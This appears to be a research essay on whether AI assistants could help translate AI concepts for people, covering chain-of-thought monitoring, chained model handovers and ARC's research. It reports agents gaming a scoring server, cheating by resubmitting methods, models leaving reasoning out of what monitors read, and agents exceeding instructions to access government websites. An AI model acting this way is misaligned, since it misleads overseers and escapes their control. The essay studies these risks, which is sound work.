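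Even if developers don't train on the reasoning, it may become less informative. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties people rely on to monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any working, solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Models tested earlier could only solve problems that would take about 6 minutes. Newer models were also better at leaving something out of their reasoning when researchers told them to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The researchers don't know how often models do this without being told.

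OpenAI relies heavily on reading its models' reasoning, but *astra is hard to monitor* quotes Pachocki describing the company's ability to do so as "progressively diminishing". A model that can do 40 minutes' worth of thinking without writing it down may have beliefs that never appear in its written reasoning. To find them, people would have to look inside the model, which would again require a translation.

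### Each generation vouching for the next

Under the remaining proposal, people would still have to understand the first assistant. To make that as easy as possible, they would begin with a weak one whose concepts are close to their own. Once they trusted it, it would help them assess a slightly stronger one, and so on, much as in Leike's plan. No assistant would have to translate concepts very far from its own.

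Suppose it takes ten handovers to reach an assistant that can translate a superintelligence. Call a handover sound if a trustworthy assistant leads people to a trustworthy successor. If each is sound with probability 0.95, independently of the others, the chance that all ten are sound is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

Small risks add up quickly over several handovers. For ten handovers to have a 95% chance of all being sound, each would need about a 99.5% chance. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured how reliable a handover would be.

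The calculation assumes that one bad handover ruins everything after it. In practice, people or a later assistant might discover the mistake and correct it. Let r be the chance that a handover puts things right after an earlier one has gone wrong. If sₙ is the chance that the assistant is trustworthy after n handovers, and people start with one that is, then

sₙ₊₁ = 0.95sₙ + r(1 − sₙ), with s₀ = 1

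The tenth successor is trustworthy with a probability of about 0.73 if the chance of repair, r, is 0.1, and 0.91 if r is 0.5. The chance of repair can therefore matter as much as the reliability of each handover. But r might be low for translation, because people would have to notice that something was wrong while relying on an untrustworthy assistant to help them find it.

Surprisingly, shared errors can make it more likely that every handover is sound. Suppose that a single flaw, such as a mistaken test of honesty, either spoils all ten handovers or spoils none, and that the chance of the flaw is 5%. Each handover is still sound with probability 0.95, but the chance that all ten are sound is now also 0.95, instead of 0.60. But every generation would have the flaw from the start, so none would be likely to notice it, and r would be close to zero. Ten handovers that all seemed to go well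 would also be little better evidence than one, like the ten papers that share an assumption.

Making errors less alike therefore helps developers only if they also find and repair those errors. This fits Korbak and colleagues' call for several layers of monitoring with "uncorrelated failure modes", since one layer can then catch what another misses. Assistants that are developed from one another and learn from similar data are unlikely to meet that condition without outside checks.

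Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) contains something like one generation of models vouching for the next. It cites the company's experience with earlier models as one reason to think new models are unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody knows about, and it includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. Anthropic also assesses the new models themselves. It acknowledges that a model's capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, which would make earlier models a poor guide to later ones.

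Translation adds a difficulty that doesn't appear in the probabilities. Suppose each assistant translates its successor's concepts into its own. To get from the tenth successor to a human, people would have to apply all the translations in turn:

τ = τ₀∘τ₁∘…∘τ₁₀

Here τ₁₀ translates the tenth successor's concepts into the ninth's, τ₁ translates the first successor's into the original assistant's, and τ₀ translates the original assistant's into ours. If any of them maps jadeite and nephrite to the same concept, the translations applied after it can't restore the distinction. Every translation could be accurate enough for the assistant that receives it, and the owners of the jade would still not learn about the change they would have cared about. A later assistant could avoid this by explaining itself to people directly, but its predecessor could then vouch only for the parts it understood.

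Smaller steps would make each translation easier but would require more of them. Twenty independent handovers, each with a 0.95 chance of success, have only a 0.36 chance of all succeeding. If halving the size of a step also halves its risk, to 2.5%, that chance rises to about 0.60, the same as with the larger steps. Smaller steps help only if the risk falls faster than the size of the step. That might happen if concepts change gradually and people can understand small changes much better than large ones. But a sudden change in how a model represents the world would remain a single large step, however carefully developers spaced the generations.

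## Whether there is a period when assistants can help in time

Cautious handovers take time. Premise 5 of the deferral argument is that there will be enough of it, and that developers will spend it on translation. Whether there is enough depends on when AI systems reach three levels of capability:

- *a*, where assistants do useful translation research
- *c*, where people can no longer check that research
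- *d*, where mismatched concepts become dangerous

The *capability window* opens when AI systems reach *a* and closes when they reach *c* or *d*, whichever comes first. If *c* came before *a*, people would lose the ability to check the assistants' work before the assistants became useful. If *d* came before *a*, the danger would arrive before assistants could help. Even if *a* comes first, the window has to stay open long enough to finish the work.

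If people had an assistant they could trust without checking its work, *c* would stop mattering. No single developer can postpone *d* by holding back its own models, because *d* depends on the most capable system anyone runs.

### Eighteen months of work in nine months

Suppose that AI systems have just reached *a* and will reach *c* in nine months and *d* some time after that. Without help, the people working on translation would need 18 months. If assistants make all of the work three times faster, it will take six months, which is soon enough. If they speed up only half of the work, that half will take three months and the other half will still take nine, for a total of 12 months, which is too long.

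In general, work that would take W months takes

T = W(1 − f + f/s)

where f is the share of the work that assistants speed up and s is how many times faster they make it. With W = 18 and s = 3:

| Share of the work that goes three times faster | Time needed | Fits in nine months? |
|---|---|---|
| All | 6 months | Yes |
| Three quarters | 9 months | Just |
| Half | 12 months | No |
| None | 18 months | No |

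Faster assistants would barely help in the third case, because the human half of the work would still fill the entire window even if the assistants did their half instantly. Leike's estimate that people would have to automate 99% of tasks to get a hundred times as much research reflects the same arithmetic.

The example also assumes that the window stays nine months long. But assistants that speed up translation research would probably also speed up research on making AI more capable. If they doubled the pace of that research, AI systems would reach *c* in four and a half months, and even translation work that took only six months would finish too late. If they sped up both kinds of research equally, the translation work would still take twice as long as the window. To finish in time, translation research has to speed up at least twice as much as AI progress does.

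Assistants could speed up the translation of AI concepts more than they speed up capabilities research, or less. Progress in capabilities may depend more on huge training runs, which extra researchers, human or AI, can't shorten. But capabilities are easier to measure, and assistants do best when they have something to measure.

### Abilities that arrive at different times

So far each threshold has been treated as a single point, but AI systems are much better at some kinds of research than others. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI performance on tasks where success is easy to verify and on open-ended ones. They test AI agents on long, messy tasks, including open-ended AI research. In the first results, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers. In the same year, Claude settled the invariant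 subspace problem, where a computer could check every step.

Reviewers also reject many papers by people, and this result may soon be out of date, since Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly. The result still shows why *a* is better understood as a series of thresholds. AI systems long ago reached the threshold for writing code that records activations, but they may be far from the threshold for saying what makes a translation correct.

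The same is true of *c*. A proof-checking kernel works equally well however capable the prover is, so for formal proofs people may never reach *c*. But they may have no reliable way to check a proposed definition of correct translation, even when the assistant is weak. In that case *c* comes before *a*, and there is no period when assistants can help with this part of the work in time.

Two observations by Pachocki suggest that the unevenness will hurt the deferral argument more than it helps. Current training methods generally improve easily measured abilities faster than others, and an AI only has to surpass people at enough things, not everything, to be very useful or very dangerous. A system could therefore reach *d* through skills that developers know how to measure, while assistants were still poor at the conceptual side of translation. The case in the table where assistants speed up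 half the work then looks more realistic than the one where they speed up all of it.

### Nine agents and a weak teacher

In April 2026, Anthropic published strong evidence that AI systems have reached *a* for at least some alignment research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 the problem of *weak-to-strong supervision*, which is how to train a strong model when the only available teacher is weaker. The weak model stands in for people, and the strong one for an AI that knows more than they do.

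The main task was to judge which of two chat replies was better. Both models were small and open: Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat was the teacher and Qwen3-4B-Base the student. The researchers measured success as the *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Here "teacher" is the weak model's accuracy, "student" is the strong model's accuracy after learning with the weak model's help, and "ceiling" is the strong model's accuracy after training on the correct answers. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a student that reaches 75% has a PGR of 0.75. A student that copied all of its teacher's mistakes would score 0. The problem resembles ELK because a human simulator also copies the mistakes of its labellers.

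Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents then worked for five days, for a total of 800 hours, and reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000. The comparison somewhat favors the agents, since they had about seven times as many working hours as two people on eight-hour days and were free to invent methods, but no plausible correction would erase a difference this large.

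Each agent could run its own experiments, share findings with the others and send its student's answers to a server that returned the PGR. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the agents made much less progress when the researchers didn't give each one a different starting point, because they all soon settled on similar ideas. A fixed workflow also held them back.

One of the best methods, with a PGR of 0.93, began by searching the strong model's internal representations, without labels, for a direction that separates true from false. Burns hoped this kind of method might recover superhuman beliefs. The agents combined the results with the weak teacher's answers, trusting an answer more when both sources agreed.

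The results carried over unevenly to other tasks. The agents' best method scored 0.94 at checking mathematics and 0.47 at checking code, still twice the score of the human-tuned methods on code. Another of their leading methods scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the top ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, it improved the result by half a point, which could have been chance. They suspect that they didn't draw out the model's knowledge well enough in this trial. They also acknowledge that the agents tend to exploit quirks of the data and models they work with.

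The agents also gamed the score:

- On mathematics problems, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right and told the student to choose it, ignoring the teacher.
- On programming problems, agents ran the code to see whether it worked, which bypassed both models.
- Some trained the student repeatedly from different random starting points and kept the luckiest result.
- Some worked out the correct answers by changing one answer at a time and watching whether the score rose.

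The researchers had not predicted these tricks. They detected and disqualified them, but the agents found new ones after each fix. Limiting how often agents could ask for a score helped only when the limit was about ten requests over hundreds of hours.

The experiment did not test the translation of concepts, because the student had to give answers people already knew, in terms they already used. More importantly, the server could return a PGR only because the researchers knew the correct answers. Even an honest agent learned something about those answers each time it asked for a score. Nobody could build such a server for an agent looking for a direct translator in the SmartVault.

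Anthropic calls the problem "unusually well-suited to automation" for this reason, and contrasts such "crisp" tasks with the fuzzier ones that alignment research often requires. It hopes that automating crisp tasks will lead to progress on fuzzy ones. If agents found a weak-to-strong method that worked across many fields, developers could use it to train agents to judge fuzzy research. That would bring *a* closer for the conceptual part of translation, but only if the method also worked where no one could score the results.

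### Ten failures that people know how to measure

A second Anthropic study, from August, was closer to everyday alignment work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small open models. These included giving in to a user's mistaken belief, following instructions hidden in a document, and answering confidently without knowing the answer. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours, and each method they proposed got about half an hour of training on one processor.

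The agents never saw the questions used to test their models. For all ten failures, their top method also improved the model on another benchmark they didn't know about. The gains persisted in models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 researchers who had published on these problems each spent up to eight hours developing an idea. Their ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human one, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' best method was partly lucky, as the best of about 150 attempts. I think it is more informative that agents did no better when they started from a researcher's idea than when they chose their own direction. On tasks like these, assistants may be able to speed up nearly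 all of the work except choosing what to measure.

The study also tried something like one generation aligning the next. Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is encouraging for the plan of successive handovers, but the audit covered only the ten failures, all of which people could already describe.

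Deception is the closest of the ten to eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). The study defines it as a model stating, under pressure, something it knows to be false. Scoring this requires an independent way to tell what the model knows, which is manageable for facts that people know too. Chen and colleagues explicitly exclude ELK from their study, placing it among tasks that are hard to supervise.

Chen and colleagues raise two problems for future work that affect whether assistants can help in time. First, agents have no score to improve if a failure is so new or rare that nobody has built a benchmark for it. A mistranslated alien concept would be such a failure. Second, an agent can try hundreds of ideas when each takes half an hour, but some failures may appear only when a model has been working for days, and researchers may need many long runs to see them reliably. They worry that alignment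 may then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. In the earlier example, translation research had to speed up at least twice as much as AI progress, but if they are right, it might speed up less than AI progress.

### How long people can keep checking

People have not yet reached *c* for the methods in the April study. Wen and colleagues could still understand the agents' ideas, and understanding and verifying them took far less time than thinking of them would have. They don't expect this to last if developers reward agents only for results. Anthropic calls what might follow "alien science", research that seems to work but that people can't verify. Training agents to make their work easy to follow might help, but an agent might learn to write clear explanations that leave out what matters.

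People also check assistants by reading their reasoning. In the August study, another AI read each agent's record of its work, including its chain of thought, and found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a better score by chance. One agent wrote that this was "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". An admission like that is easy to catch, and Chen and colleagues note that the agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection. An agent that cheated without writing down its reasons would be harder to distinguish from one repeating an experiment to check the result.

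OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) explains that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring its actions and outputs alone. *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025) gives two reasons why this works: current models are designed in a way that forces them to write out their reasoning on difficult tasks, and they struggle to leave information out even when told to. It also lists developments that could stop this from working, including a drift away from readable English and a switch to reasoning without words.

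OpenAI's policy has been to avoid rewarding or penalising models' reasoning itself. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), Pachocki said the company had designed its training to minimise the chance that models would learn to lie in their chains of thought. But Pachocki explained in September that leaving the reasoning alone is getting harder, because models increasingly mix it with messages to people, other AIs and software tools, and developers have to supervise many of those messages.

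He also pointed to trends like those that Taylor and colleagues found, with models getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and at doing without it. These trends weaken the features that Korbak thought made monitoring possible, less than a year after he described them. This suggests that *c* may be close for checks that depend on reading an assistant's thoughts.

People can read an assistant's reasoning to see whether it is working honestly, but that is only part of checking a translation. If an assistant sincerely but wrongly believed it had found the direct translator, its chain of thought would be reassuring and accurate about its intentions. So *c* could arrive for translation research even if reasoning stayed perfectly readable. It could also arrive later than these trends suggest if the research produced proofs or experiments that people could check without knowing what the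 assistant was thinking.

Developers can spend money to postpone *c*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. The company estimates that this monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. Pachocki hopes that combining such detectors with chain-of-thought monitoring will help, and doesn't consider the difficulties insurmountable. But developers can most easily train a detector to recognise misbehaviour they can already describe.

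### How fast the thresholds might arrive

If AI systems improve quickly, they can cross even a wide gap between *a* and *c* in a few months. Based on OpenAI's internal results, Pachocki strongly expects that the recent speed of progress could continue into *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems increasingly drive their own development. He thinks that, on the current path, the next few years are likely to bring jumps in capability at least as large as those since 2023.

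OpenAI has also published figures on how much its researchers use AI. *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they now get 3.1 days of work from agents for every day they work themselves. At the start of 2026, the median researcher made modest use of coding agents. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at OpenAI's customer prices, and the top tenth were using more than $7,000.

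These figures measure how much work the agents do, but not how much they speed up research. Some of that work may be failed experiments or tasks that nobody would otherwise have bothered to do. The figures also cover the whole research organisation, so they don't show how much of the work concerns alignment. But they are evidence that the assistants are already speeding up, or at least contributing to, the progress that would end the period when assistants can help in time.

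Nobody has comparable evidence about *d*. Researchers can measure how well a model writes code or solves problems without visible reasoning, but they have no measure of how far its concepts have drifted from human ones, let alone how much drift would be dangerous. A laboratory could pass *d* without knowing it, so it is risky to plan on using the last few months before *d*, even if the window is long.

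### Whether companies would use the time

A period when assistants can help is useful only if developers use them for translation during it. Critics of plans to automate alignment research doubt that they will. AI companies already employ many people who could work on alignment, but most of their researchers work on making models more capable. When their AI systems become as good as those researchers, the companies may divide the new labour in the same way. Even a company with a lead of a few months could argue that it had to keep going to stay ahead.

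One reply is that a small share of research might be enough. If a company always devoted 5% of its research to alignment, alignment research would grow as the assistants improved. But other research would grow just as fast, so this helps only if alignment gains more from the extra labour. Translation would also have to compete for its part of the 5% with problems that are easier to measure and already cause trouble.

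OpenAI does try to bring *a* closer. Pachocki writes that the company could make its models better at mathematics research but has given this lower priority because self-improvement and automated alignment research seem more urgent. He observes that progress on alignment has usually been closely tied to general progress in AI, so a company that builds an alignment assistant is also likely to be building a good capabilities researcher. He also thinks the need to defend against other AIs is one strong argument for training much smarter models quickly. Even a company that cares about safety may therefore have reasons to use its assistants for something other than translation.

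OpenAI has slowed down at least twice since the start of 2026, though before then it was easy to believe that no leading company would. In August it announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and was keeping its largest planned run on hold. It said it did so because its agents had been involved in a security incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and because an upcoming model might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework. It wrote that the new security measures had caused "great cost and delays" to its research.

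The second pause came after OpenAI disclosed that agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without permission. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*). During the pause, it also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's head of safety systems said the model had become more persistent at completing tasks but "didn't quite meet the bar" on unauthorised behaviour (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

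OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, says in Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) that shifting the company's focus to safety is worth it to maintain confidence that American companies are developing AI responsibly.

These pauses are good evidence that developers can make more time, and that they sometimes will when something has visibly gone wrong. But the two pauses together lasted only 25 days. To fit 12 months of work into a nine-month window, developers would need to add three months, more than three times the length of both pauses combined. OpenAI also released GPT-6 Astra about two weeks after announcing the first pause.

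A pause gives assistants more time to help only if they keep working during it. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. An automated researcher needs these abilities. OpenAI restored limited code execution fairly quickly and moved safety and alignment work to the new, more secure systems first. This order made sense if the aim was to help alignment catch up, but the assistants still lost some of the time the company had gained.

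OpenAI used the August pause mainly to isolate its models from the internet more strictly, test its defences and extend its monitoring. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published during the September pause, proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Its guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of misaligned behaviour. All of this responds to dangers that people can describe in ordinary terms, such as an agent breaking into a website. Those dangers arrived first, so it was reasonable to deal with them first. But when *d* approaches, urgent and familiar problems like these may already be taking up whatever time developers can gain.

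A visible incident prompted each pause. Mismatched concepts might never cause such an incident, so developers would have to pause because of an argument or a measurement.

In November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises the proposal, under which developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards at each of several capability thresholds. The first check would cover how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI argues that shared rules are necessary because a lab that holds back alone can fall behind its competitors.

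If every leading developer followed such a rule, none would train models far beyond the point where people could monitor them, and assistants could keep working until people could monitor them again. The time available for assistants to help would then depend less on how fast AI could improve. But OpenAI has not specified the first threshold or what evidence would count as passing. A check on monitoring could also miss the problem of translation, since people might follow everything an assistant does and still be unable to tell whether its τ is correct.

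## Groundwork that could be done before assistants are relied on

A longer window helps only if people know what to ask the assistants for. Christiano and colleagues gave a similar reason in 2021 for working on ELK even if nobody found a complete solution. They argued that if finding a better approach to alignment will be one of the most important jobs for AI systems, people should do more of it in advance. This would show whether the job is feasible and make it easier to hand over to assistants that are good at some parts of it, bad at others, and in need of close supervision.

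One of ARC's predictions suggests that such work can be useful. In ARC's 2022 contest, several entrants proposed rewarding a reporter when a second AI could use its answers to guess the predictor's activations. ARC objected, from theory alone, that this score need not depend on truth, because the reporter could pass on the information through its word choice or through arbitrary answers to questions that people can't check. Four years later, the experiment with false summaries bore out this objection for Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, which have much the same design.

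The alternative is to wait and learn from how current methods fail. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano doubts that this would teach people much. A model that hacks into a company to get a higher score and one that tries to take over a government could differ only in ability, so the later failure might reveal nothing new. He also expects human attention to be scarce by then, because AI would be speeding everything up and immediate threats would keep people busy. Conceptual research by AI systems might still be poor, and people might struggle to quickly understand even good AI solutions in fields they had never explored.

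Some kinds of advance work would save more time than others. In the earlier example, translation needed 18 months of human work, assistants could do half of it three times faster, and the window lasted nine months. Suppose people do three months of that work before the window opens.

| Work done in advance | Time still needed |
|---|---|
| None | 12 months |
| Three months of the half that assistants speed up | 11 months |
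| Three months of the half that only people can do | 9 months |

Assistants probably can't speed up the conceptual part of the work, where people have no good way to judge the results. Good groundwork should therefore help people state what makes a translation correct, or recognise a correct one. Building a slightly better probe for "diamond" does neither, and assistants can already build probes.

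### Concepts that another observer must be able to express

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) asked when one observer can be certain that their concepts can be expressed in terms of another observer's. Their answer concerns *latent variables*, the unobserved variables a model uses to explain observations. The temperature of a gas is a latent variable for someone who sees only its moving molecules.

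Suppose the observations come in two parts, X₁ and X₂, such as the molecules in two distant regions of a container. A latent variable Λ is *natural* if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** once Λ is known, neither part gives any further information about the other, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy:** each part is enough to determine Λ by itself, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

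Temperature approximately meets both conditions when the gas is in equilibrium. It can be measured from either region, and someone who knows it learns almost nothing more about the molecules in one region by studying those in the other.

With two parts, redundancy means that we can leave out either one and still recover Λ. With more than two, recovering Λ from each part alone is a stronger requirement than recovering it when any one part is missing. For example, any 999 of 1,000 rolls of a loaded die reveal its bias well, but a single roll reveals very little. Wentworth and Lorell avoid this problem by treating the first 500 rolls as one part and the last 500 as the other.

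Their main theorem is about two observers, Alice and Bob, with latent variables Λᴬ and Λᴮ. It assumes that:

- Alice and Bob divide the observations into the same two parts.
- They assign the same probabilities to everything they might observe in those parts.
- Each observer's latent variable satisfies mediation.

Under these assumptions, Alice can be certain that Λᴬ is a function of Λᴮ, whatever Λᴮ is, if and only if Λᴬ is natural. If Alice is a person and Bob is an AI, that function is τ for one concept.

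The "if" half holds because Λᴮ accounts for everything that X₁ and X₂ have in common. X₁ and X₂ each determine Λᴬ on their own, so Λᴬ is something they have in common, and Λᴮ must determine it too. For the "only if" half, suppose Bob uses X₁ as his latent variable. This is allowed because X₂ adds no information about X₁ once X₁ is known. Alice's guarantee has to cover this case, so Λᴬ must be a function of X₁ alone. Bob could equally have used X₂, so Λᴬ must also be a function of X₂ alone, which completes the redundancy condition.

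In practice the conditions hold only approximately, and the theorem allows for this. For example, suppose someone flips a biased coin in two batches of 1,000 flips. At the start, every bias between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Bob thinks in terms of the exact bias, which makes the two batches independent. Alice knows only whether the first batch came up mostly heads or mostly tails.

The first batch settles Alice's question exactly, and the second almost always gives the same answer. They tend to disagree only when the coin is nearly fair. Wentworth and Lorell measure the remaining uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. Someone who sees only the second batch has, on average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty about Alice's answer. This is the error in redundancy, ε_red. The error in mediation, ε_med, is zero. According to the theorem, the uncertainty that remains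 for someone who knows Bob's bias is at most

ε_med + 2ε_red = 0 + 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits

A direct calculation gives about 0.04 bits, so Bob's concept determines Alice's more closely than the bound requires. Bob might describe the coin by how far its centre of mass lies from the middle, without needing a word for "mostly heads". If his description makes the two batches independent, he has the information he needs to answer Alice.

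Alice's concept, "mostly heads", isn't natural because it fails mediation. If the first batch had 900 heads, the second will probably have about 900 too, and her concept doesn't capture this. The translation still works because the result behind the theorem requires only that Alice's variable satisfy redundancy and Bob's satisfy mediation. This is encouraging for ontology identification, where people only need to translate a detailed AI concept into a cruder human one.

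The theorem partly answers ARC's open question about what makes a translation correct. If two latent variables are both natural over the same observations, each determines the other, so there is a definite way to match them. If Wentworth is right that capable learners converge on much the same concepts, many human concepts may be close to natural.

But natural latents don't always exist. Also, the theorem shows only that a function exists, and that function might be too long to find or use. Wentworth and Lorell call their conditions a first step, and add that two observers would still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents.

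The SmartVault example shows a further limit of the theorem. Let X₁ and X₂ be footage from two cameras pointed at the pedestal. If a thief puts a picture of the diamond in front of both cameras, the footage still agrees, and the concept the two parts share is that a diamond appears on screen. The theorem guarantees that the AI can express this concept, but this is the concept a human simulator would report.

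We could replace the second camera with the hidden scale under the pedestal. What the two parts had in common would then depend more on whether the diamond was there. But people fooled by the footage would predict that the scale shows the diamond's weight, and the AI would predict that it doesn't. The theorem requires them to make the same predictions, so it wouldn't apply. People and the AI could match their concepts on ordinary days, when their predictions agree, but a direct translator and a human simulator also agree on those days.

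Current AI could probably do much of the remaining mathematics. A model that can settle the invariant subspace problem might be able to work out what happens when Alice and Bob make slightly different predictions, or when their latent variables explain only part of what the observations share. Assistants could also search a trained network for variables that meet the two conditions, and people could check the results numerically without labelling any thefts. People would still have to choose which parts of the world to compare and decide whether the variable an assistant found was what they meant by "diamond".

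### Explaining a forecast without translating it

After the ELK report, ARC looked for a way to use an AI's knowledge without first expressing it in human concepts. The SmartVault's predictor normally forecasts footage of a diamond because the diamond is there. After a well-hidden theft, it forecasts the same footage because there is a picture in front of the camera. If people had an explanation of the normal forecasts, they might notice when a forecast had a different cause. ARC calls this approach *mechanistic anomaly detection*.

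This groundwork requires explanations that do more than summarise how a network has behaved so far. Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 account by one of its researchers, calls an estimate *mechanistic* if it never assumes that unseen behaviour resembles behaviour already seen. One of its examples, from number theory, is estimating the average score of the numbers below 2³⁰ (about a billion), where a number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number.

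Suppose we check 1,000 numbers and they all score +1. Sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimate starts at zero, on the presumption that the two scores balance out. The checked numbers raise it by only 1,000/2³⁰, or about one in a million. If nearly all the other numbers also scored +1, this estimate would be badly wrong. ARC claims that there would then be some reason for the pattern, which someone could find and add to the estimate. Similarly, 1,000 tests in which a model behaved well don't by themselves show how it would behave elsewhere.

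ARC began by estimating how often a model would produce very rare outputs. *Low probability estimation*, a talk on this work, reports that mechanistic methods, which look inside the network, beat simple sampling. The team then moved to theory, using simpler networks with random weights. By 2025 it had formulated the *matching sampling principle*, a conjecture that mechanistic estimates can always do at least as well as sampling with the same amount of computation.

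*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) gives ARC's results for random networks in full. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a simple neural network in which every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next. The task is to use a particular network's weights to estimate its average output when its inputs follow a bell curve.

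The method works through the network one layer at a time. Suppose that a neuron's input follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and that the neuron outputs this input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Its average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40, which can be calculated without running the neuron. Each neuron in the next layer adds up many such outputs, so its input is again close to a bell curve. The method describes each layer with *cumulants*. First-order cumulants are averages, second-order ones measure how neurons vary together, and higher-order ones describe departures from the bell curve. Tracking higher orders takes more computation but usually gives a better estimate if the layers are wide enough.

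For networks of a fixed depth, Wu and colleagues proved that their best method can reach a given accuracy with about n times less computation than sampling, where n is the number of neurons in a layer. The proof covers only high accuracies and a restricted class of neurons. In experiments with 256 neurons per layer, the method's squared error was about 1,000 times smaller than sampling's in networks with two hidden layers and 10–100 times smaller in networks with four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed versions of the method did worse than sampling.

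The method did especially well on rare events. With enough computation for 5,695 samples, sampling is worse than guessing zero for any event rarer than about one in 5,695. The new method's error was still below 30% for events 100 times rarer. This matters for safety because the worst behaviour might never occur in a feasible number of tests.

None of this has yet worked for trained networks. The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026) explains that ARC started with random networks because even tiny trained ones are too hard. ARC plans to begin with an estimate that works before training and adjust it after each training step. It launched the contest to find better methods for deep random networks and offered at least $100,000 in prizes. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the second phase used networks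 with 16 layers of 1,024 neurons and closed to submissions on 17 October 2026.

ARC has a practical reason to follow a network's training from the start. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so that its code reveals only what the program does. If a network's weights could hide its workings that well, nobody could explain the network by studying it after training. If ARC is right that people need a record of training, developers can't safely leave the whole problem until later. Assistants given a finished system without one might be unable to explain it, and developers might have to train it again.

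The ARC researcher's account is frank about how much is missing:

| What ARC's plan needs | Where it stood in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Estimates of a network's behaviour that don't rely on sampling | They work for wide random networks with few layers |
| A way to find the structure that training adds | Nobody fully understands even one non-trivial example |
| A way to handle real-world inputs | Researchers have definite questions but have spent little time on them |
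| A precise statement of what counts as good behaviour | It is perhaps the most neglected part |
| Detection of outputs that look good for the wrong reasons | Nobody has stated a precise conjecture |

The last item is mechanistic anomaly detection, which is optional in ARC's plan but the most relevant to translation. The researcher couldn't say how it would work and didn't think anyone else at ARC could either.

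Christiano explained in the discussion of *Returning to ARC* how far the other parts might go without translation. An ARC-style explanation of a chess program would never include the statement that the program was not trying to win. But its estimate of the program's chance of winning would be lower in games where the program wasn't trying. In the same way, people could estimate the probability that an investigation of some event would find something horribly wrong. That probability should rise sharply when a model starts trying to take over, even though nobody has translated the model's idea of a takeover.

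This is an attractive way to avoid translation. To protect the diamond, people could ask what a thorough inspection of the vault would find. But this doesn't help if the theft is hidden too well for any inspection to reveal. Christiano acknowledges this limitation and says that overcoming it would require philosophical work on how to refer to the causes of what people observe, not just to the observations. That is very close to the problem of specifying a direct translator.

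Another commenter objected that explaining a network wouldn't show which differences inside it matter to people, because the same action might be helpful in one setting and manipulative in another, depending on facts outside the network. This seems right as a criticism of any claim that explanations alone would solve alignment. It is a weaker objection to narrow elicitation, since whether the diamond is in the vault doesn't depend on what anyone wants.

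*Obstacles in ARC's agenda* raises a more technical worry about explanations of limited size, which have to leave most things out. To be useful, such an explanation must include any secret plans the model has, even if they don't affect its performance in training, but omit countless other details that don't affect it either. The critic couldn't see how a search could separate the two. Someone who had returned to ARC replied that its answers to most such questions were much clearer in 2026 than in 2025, though not necessarily more comforting.

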